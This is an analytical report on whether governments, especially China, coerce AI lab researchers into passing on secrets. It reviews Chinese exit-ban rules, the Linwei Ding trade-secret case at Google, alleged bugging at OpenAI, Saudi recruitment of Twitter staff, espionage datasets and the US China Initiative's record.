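*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (Global Times, 2026) reports China's immigration authority as saying that the rules would not affect ordinary family visits, study or business. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, add that officials may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The text supports them, since both grounds for stopping someone require a breach of some rule. But if officials treated a refusal to help state security as unlawful, Article 4 would let them punish it without the criminal trial they would probably struggle to justify. In *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026), the Singapore political scientist Chong Ja Ian called the relevant terms vague and easily adjusted,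 and said outsiders would learn how China uses the power only from actual cases. The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported that the rules were aimed partly at Chinese citizens working for foreign companies (relayed by the Thai site RYT9, 2026).

However, an exit ban is a poor way to get secrets out of a lab. If the engineer didn't come back from New Year, her employer would notice and cut off her access, so officers would get only what she already knew. They would do better to question her for an afternoon, mention that a ban is possible, and let her return to work while she still had access.

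### Property and careers

Hong Kong's government put pressure on Kevin Yam, a lawyer and Australian citizen in Melbourne who had called for sanctions on Hong Kong officials. In December 2024 it suspended his right to practise law in Hong Kong and made it an offence for people there to handle money or property for him. The police had already offered a reward for his arrest, and the government wanted him to give himself up.

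An engineer at a leading lab probably earns enough to bear the loss of a flat in Hangzhou, but the threat is more serious if her parents live there. Threats to a career work best on researchers who intend to return to China, for example to become a professor at Tsinghua University, rather than settle abroad.

### Consulates, classmates and contacts

Some students abroad must report to their government as a condition of their funding. *Uncovering Chinese Academic Espionage at Stanford*, a 2025 investigation by the student newspaper The Stanford Review, reports that the China Scholarship Council, a government body, funds an estimated 15 per cent of Chinese students at American universities. Experts told the newspaper that scholarship holders must regularly send "Situation Reports" on their research to Chinese diplomats. This gives consular officers a routine reason to ask for more detail about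 a project. If a student breaks the scholarship's terms, the guarantors, who are often relatives, can face financial penalties.

Other approaches begin with friendly contact. The newspaper describes a man calling himself Charles Chen who posed as a Stanford student for years and contacted several women, nearly all of whom studied China. He urged one of them to visit Beijing at his expense and to talk only on the Chinese version of WeChat, a messaging app, then asked her to delete her screenshots of their conversation. Experts who helped her judged that he probably worked for China's Ministry of State Security. The newspaper doesn't describe any threat, but Chinese authorities could have pressured her in person if she had gone to Beijing.

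### From dissidents to engineers

Most of the people in these cases had either criticised the Chinese government or fled it, and larger collections of cases show a similar pattern. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, used official Chinese figures in 2022 to estimate that about 10,000 people had returned under Fox Hunt and related campaigns, most of them suspected of economic crimes. Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, attributes roughly a fifth of the incidents it has recorded worldwide since 2014 to China, but it counts only physical acts such as assault, detention and deportation, so a visit to someone's father would not be included. The British parliamentary committee whose 2025 report Cheng welcomed was also concerned mainly with governments silencing exiles and critics in the UK.

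Writers on AI sometimes overstate this record. Lohn told the US-China commission that Beijing had "tempted or coerced" AI researchers to China, and he gave Fox Hunt as his example of coercion. His source is a 2020 press conference by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, about the charges in the Xu Jin case. Xu was not an AI researcher.

Coercing an engineer is also harder than silencing a dissident. An officer who threatens a dissident can check online whether the person has stopped speaking, and he may want other exiles to hear of the threat. To get a lab's training methods, he needs the engineer to keep her job and tell him the truth without raising suspicion. She could give him last year's method or leave out a setting it needs to work. Chinese developers could test what she sent, but that would use computing power they are short of.

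Coercion also gives a researcher a reason to turn against the intelligence officer who is pressuring her. William Sebold, a German-born American who had worked in aircraft factories, went to see his mother in Germany in 1939. German intelligence pressed him to spy in the United States, and he agreed because he feared for his family. He then told the American consulate in Cologne. Back in New York, he ran a radio station for the Germans that FBI agents operated. The investigation broke up the German network and ended with the conviction of 33 spies.

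In research for the US Defense Department on Americans caught spying since 1947, Katherine Herbig found that coercion was among the rarest motives. Most of her subjects were born in the United States and had no parents living under the government they spied for, so her finding applies less to the engineer than it first seems to. It does suggest that intelligence services tend to prefer willing recruits when they have a choice.

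If the engineer went to the FBI, the harm to Beijing would extend beyond the single case. Labs might move other Chinese nationals off sensitive work, including any who were already helping China willingly. The Cipher Brief argued that the National Intelligence Law had backfired by drawing suspicion onto Chinese citizens and companies everywhere, and cited the exclusion of Huawei from Australian and Swedish 5G networks. Travel limits can also backfire. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), Bloomberg suggested that they could push ambitious specialists to leave China early in their careers.

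Coercion can still work against engineers, because an officer may not need lasting help. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) report that the lab researchers they interviewed generally believed a single algorithmic insight could make training ten times more efficient. One expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. If that is right, one conversation under duress in Hangzhou could be more useful to the officer than a year of reluctant reports. An officer can also combine methods, paying for harmless favours first and mentioning the engineer's parents only when the engineer tries to stop.

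### Claims about researchers

Three investigations from 2025 deal with academics or lab staff, and people who fear compulsion at AI labs often rely on them.

| Investigation | Who gave evidence | How it found them | Support for the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stanford Review | Over a dozen students, professors and China experts, mostly anonymous | No method given | Records, further interviews or expert opinion "where possible" |
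| UK-China Transparency | 50 China studies scholars in Britain, anonymous | A survey | Some accounts second-hand, from students through academics |
| Gladstone AI | Over 100 specialists, including lab staff and former intelligence officers | Partly the authors' own contacts | Mostly the judgement of unnamed professionals |

The Stanford Review comes closest to describing compulsion for technical secrets. Matthew Turpin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told its reporters that police in China had called in parents and relatives "for a talk" to encourage students abroad to hand over information. He spoke under his own name, which gives the claim some weight, but the article does not identify any student this happened to. One anonymous Chinese student said that many Chinese nationals at Stanford have handlers. An anonymous expert said that "a select number" of the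 roughly 1,129 Chinese students there have them, which could mean a handful.

The article's main named example, the case of Chen Song, is weak evidence for its claim that the party demands total compliance. Prosecutors charged Song, a visiting researcher at Stanford, in 2020 with lying about her employer to hide her links to the Chinese military and get a visa, and the Justice Department dropped the charge in 2021. Compliance varies, according to an expert the article cites, who said that some students hand over as little as they can, others cooperate to keep their scholarships, and others collect eagerly for their own advantage. Stanford (2025) replied that it does no secret research and was looking into the reports.

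UK-China Transparency, a charity, asked about pressure on people who study China. JURIST's *Report reveals Chinese influence on UK schools and students* (2025) summarises respondents' claims that they were under surveillance and that their families in China had been threatened. Times Higher Education's *China's campus repression being 'partially replicated' in UK* (2025) reports that one academic passed on Chinese students' accounts of police asking them to monitor events at their British university. This is a demand for information under pressure, which is closer to the engineer's case than a demand for silence. But the police wanted to know what classmates were saying, and they have different reasons to be interested in a historian of modern China and in a machine-learning engineer.

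The Chinese embassy denied the findings, and the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper, complained that the charity's methods were not transparent. The newspaper is hardly neutral about China, but fifty anonymous replies cannot show how common such pressure is, because scholars who have experienced it are more likely to answer. The replies are better evidence that it happens, unless several respondents independently invented or misunderstood the same thing.

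Gladstone AI's study is the only one of the three about labs. Former intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris about a sequence of threats that starts with relatives' healthcare or careers, moves on to confiscating property, and ends with imprisonment or disappearance in China and intimidation in the United States. The published cases of dissidents and fugitives make most of these steps believable. Harris and Harris also judge that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading lab, but their section on staff names no employee who was coerced. One official told them that unpublished Google research had turned up among students in China, but did not say how it got there.

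During a power cut at a Berkeley dormitory, Chinese students supposedly panicked because they could not make a timed check-in and feared that a mother's insulin might not arrive as a result. A resident assistant told American counterintelligence staff, and a former national security executive heard about it and later recounted it. Even if the account is accurate, it describes the monitoring of students, and the executive's description of them as "operatives" is his own inference.

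### Why a victim might say nothing

John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued in June 2026 that this kind of pressure is often deliberately hidden, which makes it hard for local authorities to detect. In his opening remarks in the committee's *China’s Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), he said that officials exploit family ties, business dependence and immigration worries. These also discourage people from reporting the pressure.

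The engineer would have to weigh what happens to her parents if the officers find out that she talked. She might also fear her own employer, because a lab that learns of the visit may take her off unreleased models while it investigates and may never put her back on. A colleague on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, would normally have at most 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. That deadline adds to the pressure on the colleague even if Chinese officers never mention it.

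Going to the FBI is also risky, since agents might suspect her or ask her to keep talking to the officers while her parents are still in Hangzhou. The Stanford Review's interviewees said they feared retaliation from Stanford's academic community as well as from Beijing. One student who had experienced espionage would not describe it even by encrypted message.

This silence limits what anyone can conclude from a lack of public cases, but some levels of risk are still more likely than others. Suppose each case of coercion has a one-in-five chance of becoming public, independently of the others. Three cases would all stay hidden about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), but 20 would all stay hidden only about 1 per cent of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). If the chance were one in fifty, all 20 would stay hidden about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

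## Have researchers at AI companies been compelled to pass on secrets?

No public case up to early December 2026 shows a government forcing an AI researcher to hand over an employer's secrets, whether through threats or under a law that obliges citizens to assist its intelligence services. The two best-documented cases at AI companies involve a Chinese engineer at Google, who stole secrets to further his own career, and a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in a meeting room.

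### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding grew up in China, moved to California at 23 and joined Google in 2019. He worked on the systems that join thousands of AI chips into a supercomputer, according to an account of his trial in The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business. By August 2020 he had almost obtained US permanent residence, but he had also begun talking to a recruiter in China. By early 2022 the recruiter had put him in touch with six Chinese companies, with little success. One of them, the delivery company Meituan, thought he lacked experience in developing graphics chips.

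That spring the recruiter introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, who was looking for a chief technology officer. The two men first spoke in May 2022. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files of notes on Google's technology to his personal Google account. He had copied text and screenshots from Google's internal site into the notes app on his work laptop, then turned the notes into PDFs. A member of Google's security team testified that the pasting removed the author names and folder details that the company's monitoring software relied on.

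Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents taken by Ding, about 14,000 pages in all, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They treated 105 of the documents, some 2,400 pages, as trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists designs for Google's own AI chips and a custom networking card, details of its graphics-chip systems, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The list covers computing infrastructure and does not include model weights.

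Rongshu offered Ding 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and he accepted. In August 2022 Yuan asked whether he would tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China to do so. He said the documents were confidential, but that people were free to share what they knew after leaving a job. He and Yuan then tried to raise money for a supercomputer business, but several large Chinese investors turned them down. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023.

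He next applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that invests in start-ups. Prosecutors said he listed a Google vice-president as a referee, with an email address he had set up himself, and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before a planned reference call. MiraclePlus accepted him, and in October 2023 he founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In slides for investors, he said he could replicate and upgrade Google's platform for Chinese conditions, and he named state-owned companies and a government think tank among his prospective customers. He also applied to a Shanghai district's talent programme, writing that he would help China develop world-class computing infrastructure.

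Google nearly missed all this. Its security staff noticed 66 uploaded files in early December 2023 and questioned Ding by video, unaware that he was in China. He had an intern swiping his badge at the California office. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Late that month, somebody outside the company told Google about his presentation in Beijing, and Google alerted the FBI. Agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to China.

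### What the court decided about China's role

On 29 January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Both sets of counts cover the same theft, but economic espionage also requires that the thief intends or knows that a foreign government, or a body it controls, will benefit.

Ding argued before trial that his conduct could not be espionage because no state had sponsored it. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed, Courthouse News reported, because the economic espionage statute does not require the foreign government to have done anything. The jury's verdict therefore does not mean that Beijing asked Ding for anything, although the FBI official who welcomed it said he stole "on behalf of China's government".

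In August 2026 Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. His reason was that prosecutors had told the jury Ding stole the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. At a hearing in June the judge said he found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. The prosecutors replied that the uploads and a later download, in December 2023, formed one continuing crime. But they had not presented the December download to the jury as a theft, and Chhabria would not let them change the case afterwards.

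MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge also found that the trial evidence tied none of Ding's Chinese colleagues to the state and did not suggest that Ding meant to give secrets to any official. The judge thought that by late 2023 Ding had only formed an intent to "make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

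An acquittal of this kind shows only that the evidence did not prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt. Still, prosecutors had Ding's messages, notes, slides and search history of internal documents, and these showed a man who felt stuck in his job and wanted to found a company. The Chinese state appears in the evidence as a possible customer and source of grants, and it was Ding who approached the state. In the case of the engineer from Hangzhou, the state approaches her.

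His defence was also odd for someone acting under orders. His lawyers said he had kept the notes for his own career. They also said he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000. Chhabria also fined him $2,500, according to Miller (2026), or $25,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

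In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus. The law behind the sanctions covers anyone who engages in or benefits from significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department therefore didn't need to show the state role that prosecutors had failed to prove.

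Ding was a Chinese citizen, so a rule against Chinese nationals would have kept him away from the files. A rule covering only "foreign persons", as export controls define them, would have stopped applying to him once he became a permanent resident. Closer attention to his conduct might also have worked, since he was uploading hundreds of files, interviewing with foreign companies and working from another continent while his badge was in California.

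### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the complaint against him, on 30 September 2026 staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had hidden it in toilet paper, apparently two days earlier, and encrypted its contents. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. Alfozan had no authority to attend meetings there, but security cameras had allegedly recorded him nearby on several dates.

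Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, gives more details from the complaint. Before the recorder appeared, Alfozan allegedly used an office tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where the company's leaders sat. Someone allegedly used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a continuous audio recorder and encrypting a memory card. On 5 October, Alfozan allegedly went into the room and looked behind the television. The same day, security staff found his bag elsewhere in the building with a second, similar recorder inside. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

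A Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. No reports in October mentioned an espionage charge. He is presumed innocent, and his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

The allegations about Saudi Arabia came in later filings, as prosecutors argued that Alfozan might flee. On 19 October they told the court that he had Saudi backing (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing*, 2026). They said he had been in contact with a member of the royal family. They also said that his wife and infant son had flown to Saudi Arabia that month on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*).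 The FBI says Alfozan also had a one-way ticket, by way of Istanbul (Gioino, *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot*, 2026).

By late November prosecutors were also alleging that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). He was out on bond by 25 November. In early December the government asked a judge to send him back to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

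If the allegations are true, the case is stronger evidence of state spying on AI labs than Ding's, because foreign officials would have been helping someone inside a lab. It is much weaker as evidence of compulsion. A military official who pays for a family's flights may be rewarding the husband, helping him escape, or moving his wife and child to where the state can reach them. The published allegations fit any of these explanations and do not include a threat.

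### Saudi Arabia and Twitter

In 2014 and 2015 a Saudi official recruited two Twitter employees who could look up users' private details. US court papers identify him only as "Foreign Official-1", and the Justice Department complaint describes him as the secretary general of a charity. American newspapers have named him as Bader al-Asaker, who ran the private office of Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince.

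One of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, managed media partnerships for the Middle East. He received a luxury watch and at least $200,000. The Chronicle's *Prosecutors block the pretrial release of Washington man accused of spying* describes him as a dual citizen of the United States and Lebanon, so no Saudi law obliged him to help. In August 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and of several other offences. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Judgment of Acquittal* upheld the verdict, and Abouammo later petitioned the Supreme Court.

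The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi engineer. Prosecutors say he looked up the data of more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, including email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can reveal a person's location. Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023) adds that an intermediary, Ahmed al-Mutairi, worked with a member of the royal family. The day after Twitter's managers confronted Alzabarah in December 2015, he flew to Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter, and he has never stood trial.

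Alzabarah resembles the engineer from Hangzhou more than anyone else in these cases does. He was a citizen of an authoritarian state who worked abroad and had access that the state wanted. The complaint describes the Saudis courting him with meetings and the prospect of reward, and prosecutors did not accuse them of threatening him. But he has not been tried, and a trial might have shown how free he felt to refuse a powerful official from his own country.

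The material also differed from an AI lab's secrets, because Twitter's records helped a government find its critics and an employee could copy them without understanding them. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, a Saudi who had mocked the kingdom from an anonymous account, received a 20-year prison sentence in 2021 and later sued Twitter over the exposure of his identity.

### Motives in the known technology cases

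The table adds several cases from neighbouring industries. They are well documented, but nobody drew them at random, so their proportions mean little.

| Person and employer | Citizenship | Who was to benefit | Motive with the best public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Chinese | His own start-up | Ambition and money |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (untried) | Saudi | Saudi Arabia, prosecutors suggest | Unknown |
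| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | American and Lebanese | Saudi officials | Money, after recruitment |
| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter (untried) | Saudi | Saudi officials | Recruitment, with hope of reward |
| Ping Li, Verizon and Infosys | American, born in China | China's Ministry of State Security | Recruitment; reasons not public |
| Xiaoqing Zheng, General Electric | American, born in China | Turbine businesses in China | Ambition and money |
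| Chenguang Gong, a sensor developer | American, born in China | Unclear | Career, with some wish to help China |
| Peter Williams, L3Harris | Australian | A Russian broker | Money |
| Anthony Levandowski, Google | French and American | His own start-up, which Uber bought | Ambition and money |

Ping Li's case is probably the closest to the visit in Hangzhou, because Chinese state security officers asked an employee of American technology companies for information and he gave it to them. Li worked for the telephone company Verizon and then the IT firm Infosys. He pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to act as an agent of China and was sentenced to four years in prison. Officers asked him about dissidents, Verizon's branch offices in China and hacking attacks on American companies, and in 2022 they asked for his new employer's cybersecurity training materials. He sometimes answered within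 days. US prosecutors called him a "cooperative contact", which closely matches the "cooperative relationships" in Article 12 of the National Intelligence Law. But they described no threat, and the arrangement had begun by 2012, well before that law existed.

Loyalty is harder to separate from self-interest than the table suggests. Gong took designs for sensors that detect missile launches and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. He had spent years applying to Chinese talent programmes, which offer money and status, and had written that he wanted to contribute to China's military electronics. People applying for government grants have good reason to sound patriotic, which makes Gong's statements and Ding's talent-programme application weaker evidence of what the two men believed.

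Zheng, an engineer convicted of conspiring to commit economic espionage, had business interests in the Chinese companies he meant to help (*United States v. Zheng*, Second Circuit, 2024). Williams, an Australian who ran a division that made hacking tools for Western governments, sold several of them for cryptocurrency. An employer that watched only citizens of hostile states would have had no reason to watch him. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the broker who bought the tools was among the first targets of the sanctions law later used against Ding's company.

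Some thefts have no link to a rival state. Levandowski took files on self-driving cars when he left Google and was sentenced in 2020 to 18 months, longer than Ding's sentence, before President Trump pardoned him. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports on a man in Arizona who conspired to steal semiconductor designs and was sentenced to time served. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying secrets of its Grok model before taking a job at OpenAI, another American lab.

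### Larger collections of cases

Katherine Herbig found coercion to be among the rarest motives for spying in her research for PERSEREC, a Defense Department centre. The 2017 edition of her study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences from 1947 to 2015. She coded their motives from published sources and compared three groups, divided by when the offenders started. Money was the most common motive for much of the Cold War, and divided loyalty became more important afterwards.

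Her study has two further limits here. First, many of her subjects held security clearances, which the US government grants only after checking for foreign ties that someone could exploit, so the people easiest to coerce had less chance of reaching secrets. AI labs do not generally select staff this way. Second, the motives were coded from press reports and court files, which often repeat the offender's own explanation. Offenders may prefer to say that they acted from principle or under pressure rather than for money. If so, the true share of coercion could be even lower than the recorded one.

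The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, keeps a list of publicly reported Chinese espionage against the United States. The 2023 version had 224 incidents since 2000. Chinese military or government employees were directly involved in 49 per cent, private Chinese citizens in 41 per cent, and non-Chinese people, usually Americans recruited by Chinese officials, in 10 per cent. More than half concerned commercial technology.

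The 41 per cent is a share of known incidents and doesn't measure how many Chinese employees spy, though campaigners sometimes treat it as a measure of the danger from Chinese staff. If 90 private citizens took part in such incidents over 23 years, that would be about four a year among hundreds of thousands of Chinese students and workers in the United States. The list does not record motive, so readers cannot tell who sold secrets and who gave in to a threat. CSIS also leaves out espionage against American firms inside China, where state security could most easily apply pressure.

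### What prosecutions miss

All these collections include only people who were caught, so they are more likely to miss coercion than greed. Ding was exposed because his ambition led him to put his name on a slide and claim Google's work as his own in front of an audience. A frightened engineer who answered questions in her parents' flat would have no company to promote and might leave no files as evidence.

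A small example shows how far this could distort the record. Suppose ten people steal from AI labs willingly and ten under threat, and that prosecutors bring public cases against half of the willing thieves but only one in twenty of the others. The expected result is five public cases of willing theft and half a case of coercion:

10 × 0.5 = 5, and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5

If equal numbers of researchers stole secrets willingly and under coercion, but the willing ones were about ten times as likely to be detected, court records would show roughly ten willing thieves for every coerced one. These detection rates are invented, and no one has measured the real ones.

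Coerced people may also appear in the record as witnesses. The FBI has good reason to treat someone who reports a threat as a witness, and to keep the person's name out of the newspapers while relatives are still in China. An engineer at GE Aviation became a witness after a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, invited him to lecture in Nanjing in 2017. The engineer helped the FBI draw Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him, and prosecutors never charged the engineer. Xu had flattered the engineer and covered his expenses rather than threatening him. But a case that began with threats could end the same way, and if it produced no arrest, the public would probably never hear of it.

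The absence of well-supported claims of compulsion in court is still some evidence against it. Defendants facing years in prison have a strong incentive to tell the judge that a foreign state threatened their family, since a threat can be a defence or at least a ground for leniency. Prosecutors would also have an incentive to raise such a threat, because it would help them portray China as the real offender. American courts have dealt with scores of trade-secret cases linked to China, and even a few well-supported claims would have become famous. Some defendants may have kept quiet to protect their parents, but it is less likely that all of them did, especially those whose close relatives had already left China.

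So the record is fairly strong evidence that compelled employees don't account for most technology theft for China's benefit. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that a few researchers at AI labs have been coerced, because the labs' secrets became valuable only recently and investigations take years. Almost two years passed between Ding's first upload and his indictment.

### What insiders believe

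Some people who have worked at the labs are far more confident than the court record justifies. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, has said with 90 per cent confidence that there are Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. Harris and Harris reached a similar judgement about every leading lab after their interviews.

These estimates are informed opinions. A researcher inside a lab may hear about suspicious logins, sudden departures and investigations that never become public. But they seldom see the FBI's files, and have little way of telling a spy from an employee who broke a rule about laptops. The estimates also may not be independent, because people in a small industry repeat the same stories to each other and to interviewers.

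Coxon's claim is plausible. The labs employ thousands of people, China's intelligence services are large, and the Saudi case, if prosecutors prove it, would show that a state with fewer resources placed or recruited someone. But "Chinese spies" includes paid recruits, volunteers and people who joined a lab to spy, as well as anyone acting under threat. Someone could accept the 90 per cent figure and still think it unlikely that any of those spies had been compelled. The figure also doesn't cover what the spies took, or whether any of them hold Chinese passports.

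### Theft by hacking

A government can also steal from a lab without help from its staff. Hacking was involved in 46 per cent of the incidents on CSIS's list, usually by people linked to the state. In January 2010 Google announced that attackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. The same campaign hit many other companies. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed new technology, a breach that the New York Times reported more than a year later. OpenAI's executives had believed that the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government, and had not told the FBI.

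For an intelligence officer, hacking has clear advantages over relying on a reluctant employee. Hackers can stay in China, beyond the reach of American police, try again after a failure, and attack many companies at once. Hacking also avoids the risk that an employee, angry about pressure on their parents, might go to the FBI. It is also well suited to stealing large files such as model weights.

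Someone who has worked on a system can explain what stolen files leave out. This is the best argument for thinking that a state would take the trouble to coerce a researcher when it also has hackers. Files such as the ones Ding copied show a rival what Google built, but an expert witness for his defence thought it very implausible that anyone could reproduce the system from them. The defence had hired the witness to support its case, but Chinese investors had also found Ding's own pitch short of technical detail.

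Officers can use the two methods together. In 2018 US prosecutors accused state security officers in Jiangsu province of working with two Chinese employees at the Suzhou office of a French aerospace company. One allegedly put malware on a company computer in 2014 at an officer's direction, and the other allegedly warned the officers when the company began to investigate. Neither employee has stood trial, and the indictment does not establish whether they acted willingly. Both lived in China, where officers could detain them, and neither needed to understand the company's technology to do what prosecutors allege.

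Better network security could also make employees in California more attractive targets, because an intelligence officer who can't get a lab's secrets by hacking has more reason to approach the people who know them.

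## What did the US China Initiative find?

Between November 2018 and February 2022, the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to find and prosecute people who passed American technology to China. Its prosecutors convicted some people of spying and theft. They also charged several professors with hiding jobs or money they had received from China, usually without alleging that the professor had given away a secret, and many of those cases failed.

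### From chip designs to grant forms

When Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the programme, he said in *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage* (2018) that the Justice Department had charged nobody with spying for China from 2013 to 2016, and three people since. His main example was a new indictment accusing a Chinese state-owned company, Fujian Jinhua, and a Taiwanese partner, UMC, of stealing memory chip designs worth up to $8.75 billion from the American manufacturer Micron. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and accepted a $60 million fine. A federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

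The programme's goals, as listed by the Department of Justice (2021), included giving trade-secret investigations enough resources and having a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in labs, universities and defence firms who were "being coopted" into handing over technology. The engineer from Hangzhou would fit that description if she gave in, since it covers people who act under threat as well as people who take money.

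In universities, prosecutors mostly found researchers who had not disclosed Chinese jobs. China began its Thousand Talents Program in 2008 to persuade scientists to bring their research to China. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, calls economic espionage a significant aspect of the program. An American professor could normally accept a paid post through such a programme without breaking the law. But US agencies that fund research ask applicants about their other posts and grants, and a professor who left the Chinese post off the form might have committed a crime.

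These cases looked easier to prove than theft because they didn't require proof of a trade secret. Under the Economic Espionage Act, prosecutors must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant knowingly took it or tried to. A false-statement charge requires a knowingly false answer that was "material", meaning capable of influencing the agency's decision. Prosecutors often added wire fraud, which requires a scheme to get money or property by deceit.

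By June 2021 the Justice Department's web page listed 71 prosecutions. APA Justice, a network that campaigns for Asian American scientists, counted 24 scientists in 23 cases in *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, though it included a few the department had not explicitly listed.

### Counting the cases

The Justice Department never defined what made a prosecution part of the initiative, so outsiders had to work out which cases belonged to it. In December 2021, MIT Technology Review published a database that its reporters had built from the department's press releases, current and deleted versions of its web page, court files and interviews. They found 77 cases against more than 150 defendants. Two days after the reporters asked for comment, the department removed 39 defendants from its page and added some others.

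Of the 148 individuals in the database, 130 (88 per cent) were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. About half of the new cases in 2020 were about what the reporters called research integrity, mainly failures to disclose information. Courts had convicted roughly a quarter of the defendants.

The conviction figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because some cases were still open and many defendants were hackers or officials in China, whom American police could not arrest. The 88 per cent is also hard to interpret, because Chinese intelligence officers often approach people of Chinese descent, and even a fair programme aimed at Beijing's agents would probably charge a disproportionate number of people in that group. To find out whether prosecutors treated people differently, researchers need to compare the outcomes for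 defendants accused of the same crime.

The lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim published two studies of prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act. The first appeared in the Cardozo Law Review in 2018 and used a sample of 187 people charged under the Act. *Racial Disparities in Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2021), produced with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, extended that work to all the prosecutions he could find in federal court records from 1996 to 2020. These involved 276 defendants in 190 cases.

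| | Western names | All Asian names | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not convicted, or only of false statements or similar offences | 11% | 26% | 25% |
| Received a summons instead of being arrested | 62% | 31% | 22% |
| Refused bail | 1.6% | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| Average sentence | 12 months | 23 months | 27 months |
| Subject of a Justice Department press release | 51% | 80% | 83% |

The first row is the most revealing. Cases against people with Asian names failed more than twice as often as cases against other defendants, which suggests that prosecutors charged them on weaker evidence. If prosecutors had required equally strong evidence for everyone, about the same share of cases should have failed in each group. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because each group had roughly a hundred people or more. Among defendants whom Kim took to be American citizens of Asian descent, a third of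 cases failed.

However, cases involving China may also fail more often for reasons unrelated to prejudice. Witnesses and documents may be in China, and prosecutors sometimes drop a charge rather than reveal classified evidence in court. Kim acknowledges that a dropped charge does not prove innocence, although he also calls these defendants "falsely accused". He could not control for how serious the thefts were, so the longer sentences may partly reflect more valuable secrets.

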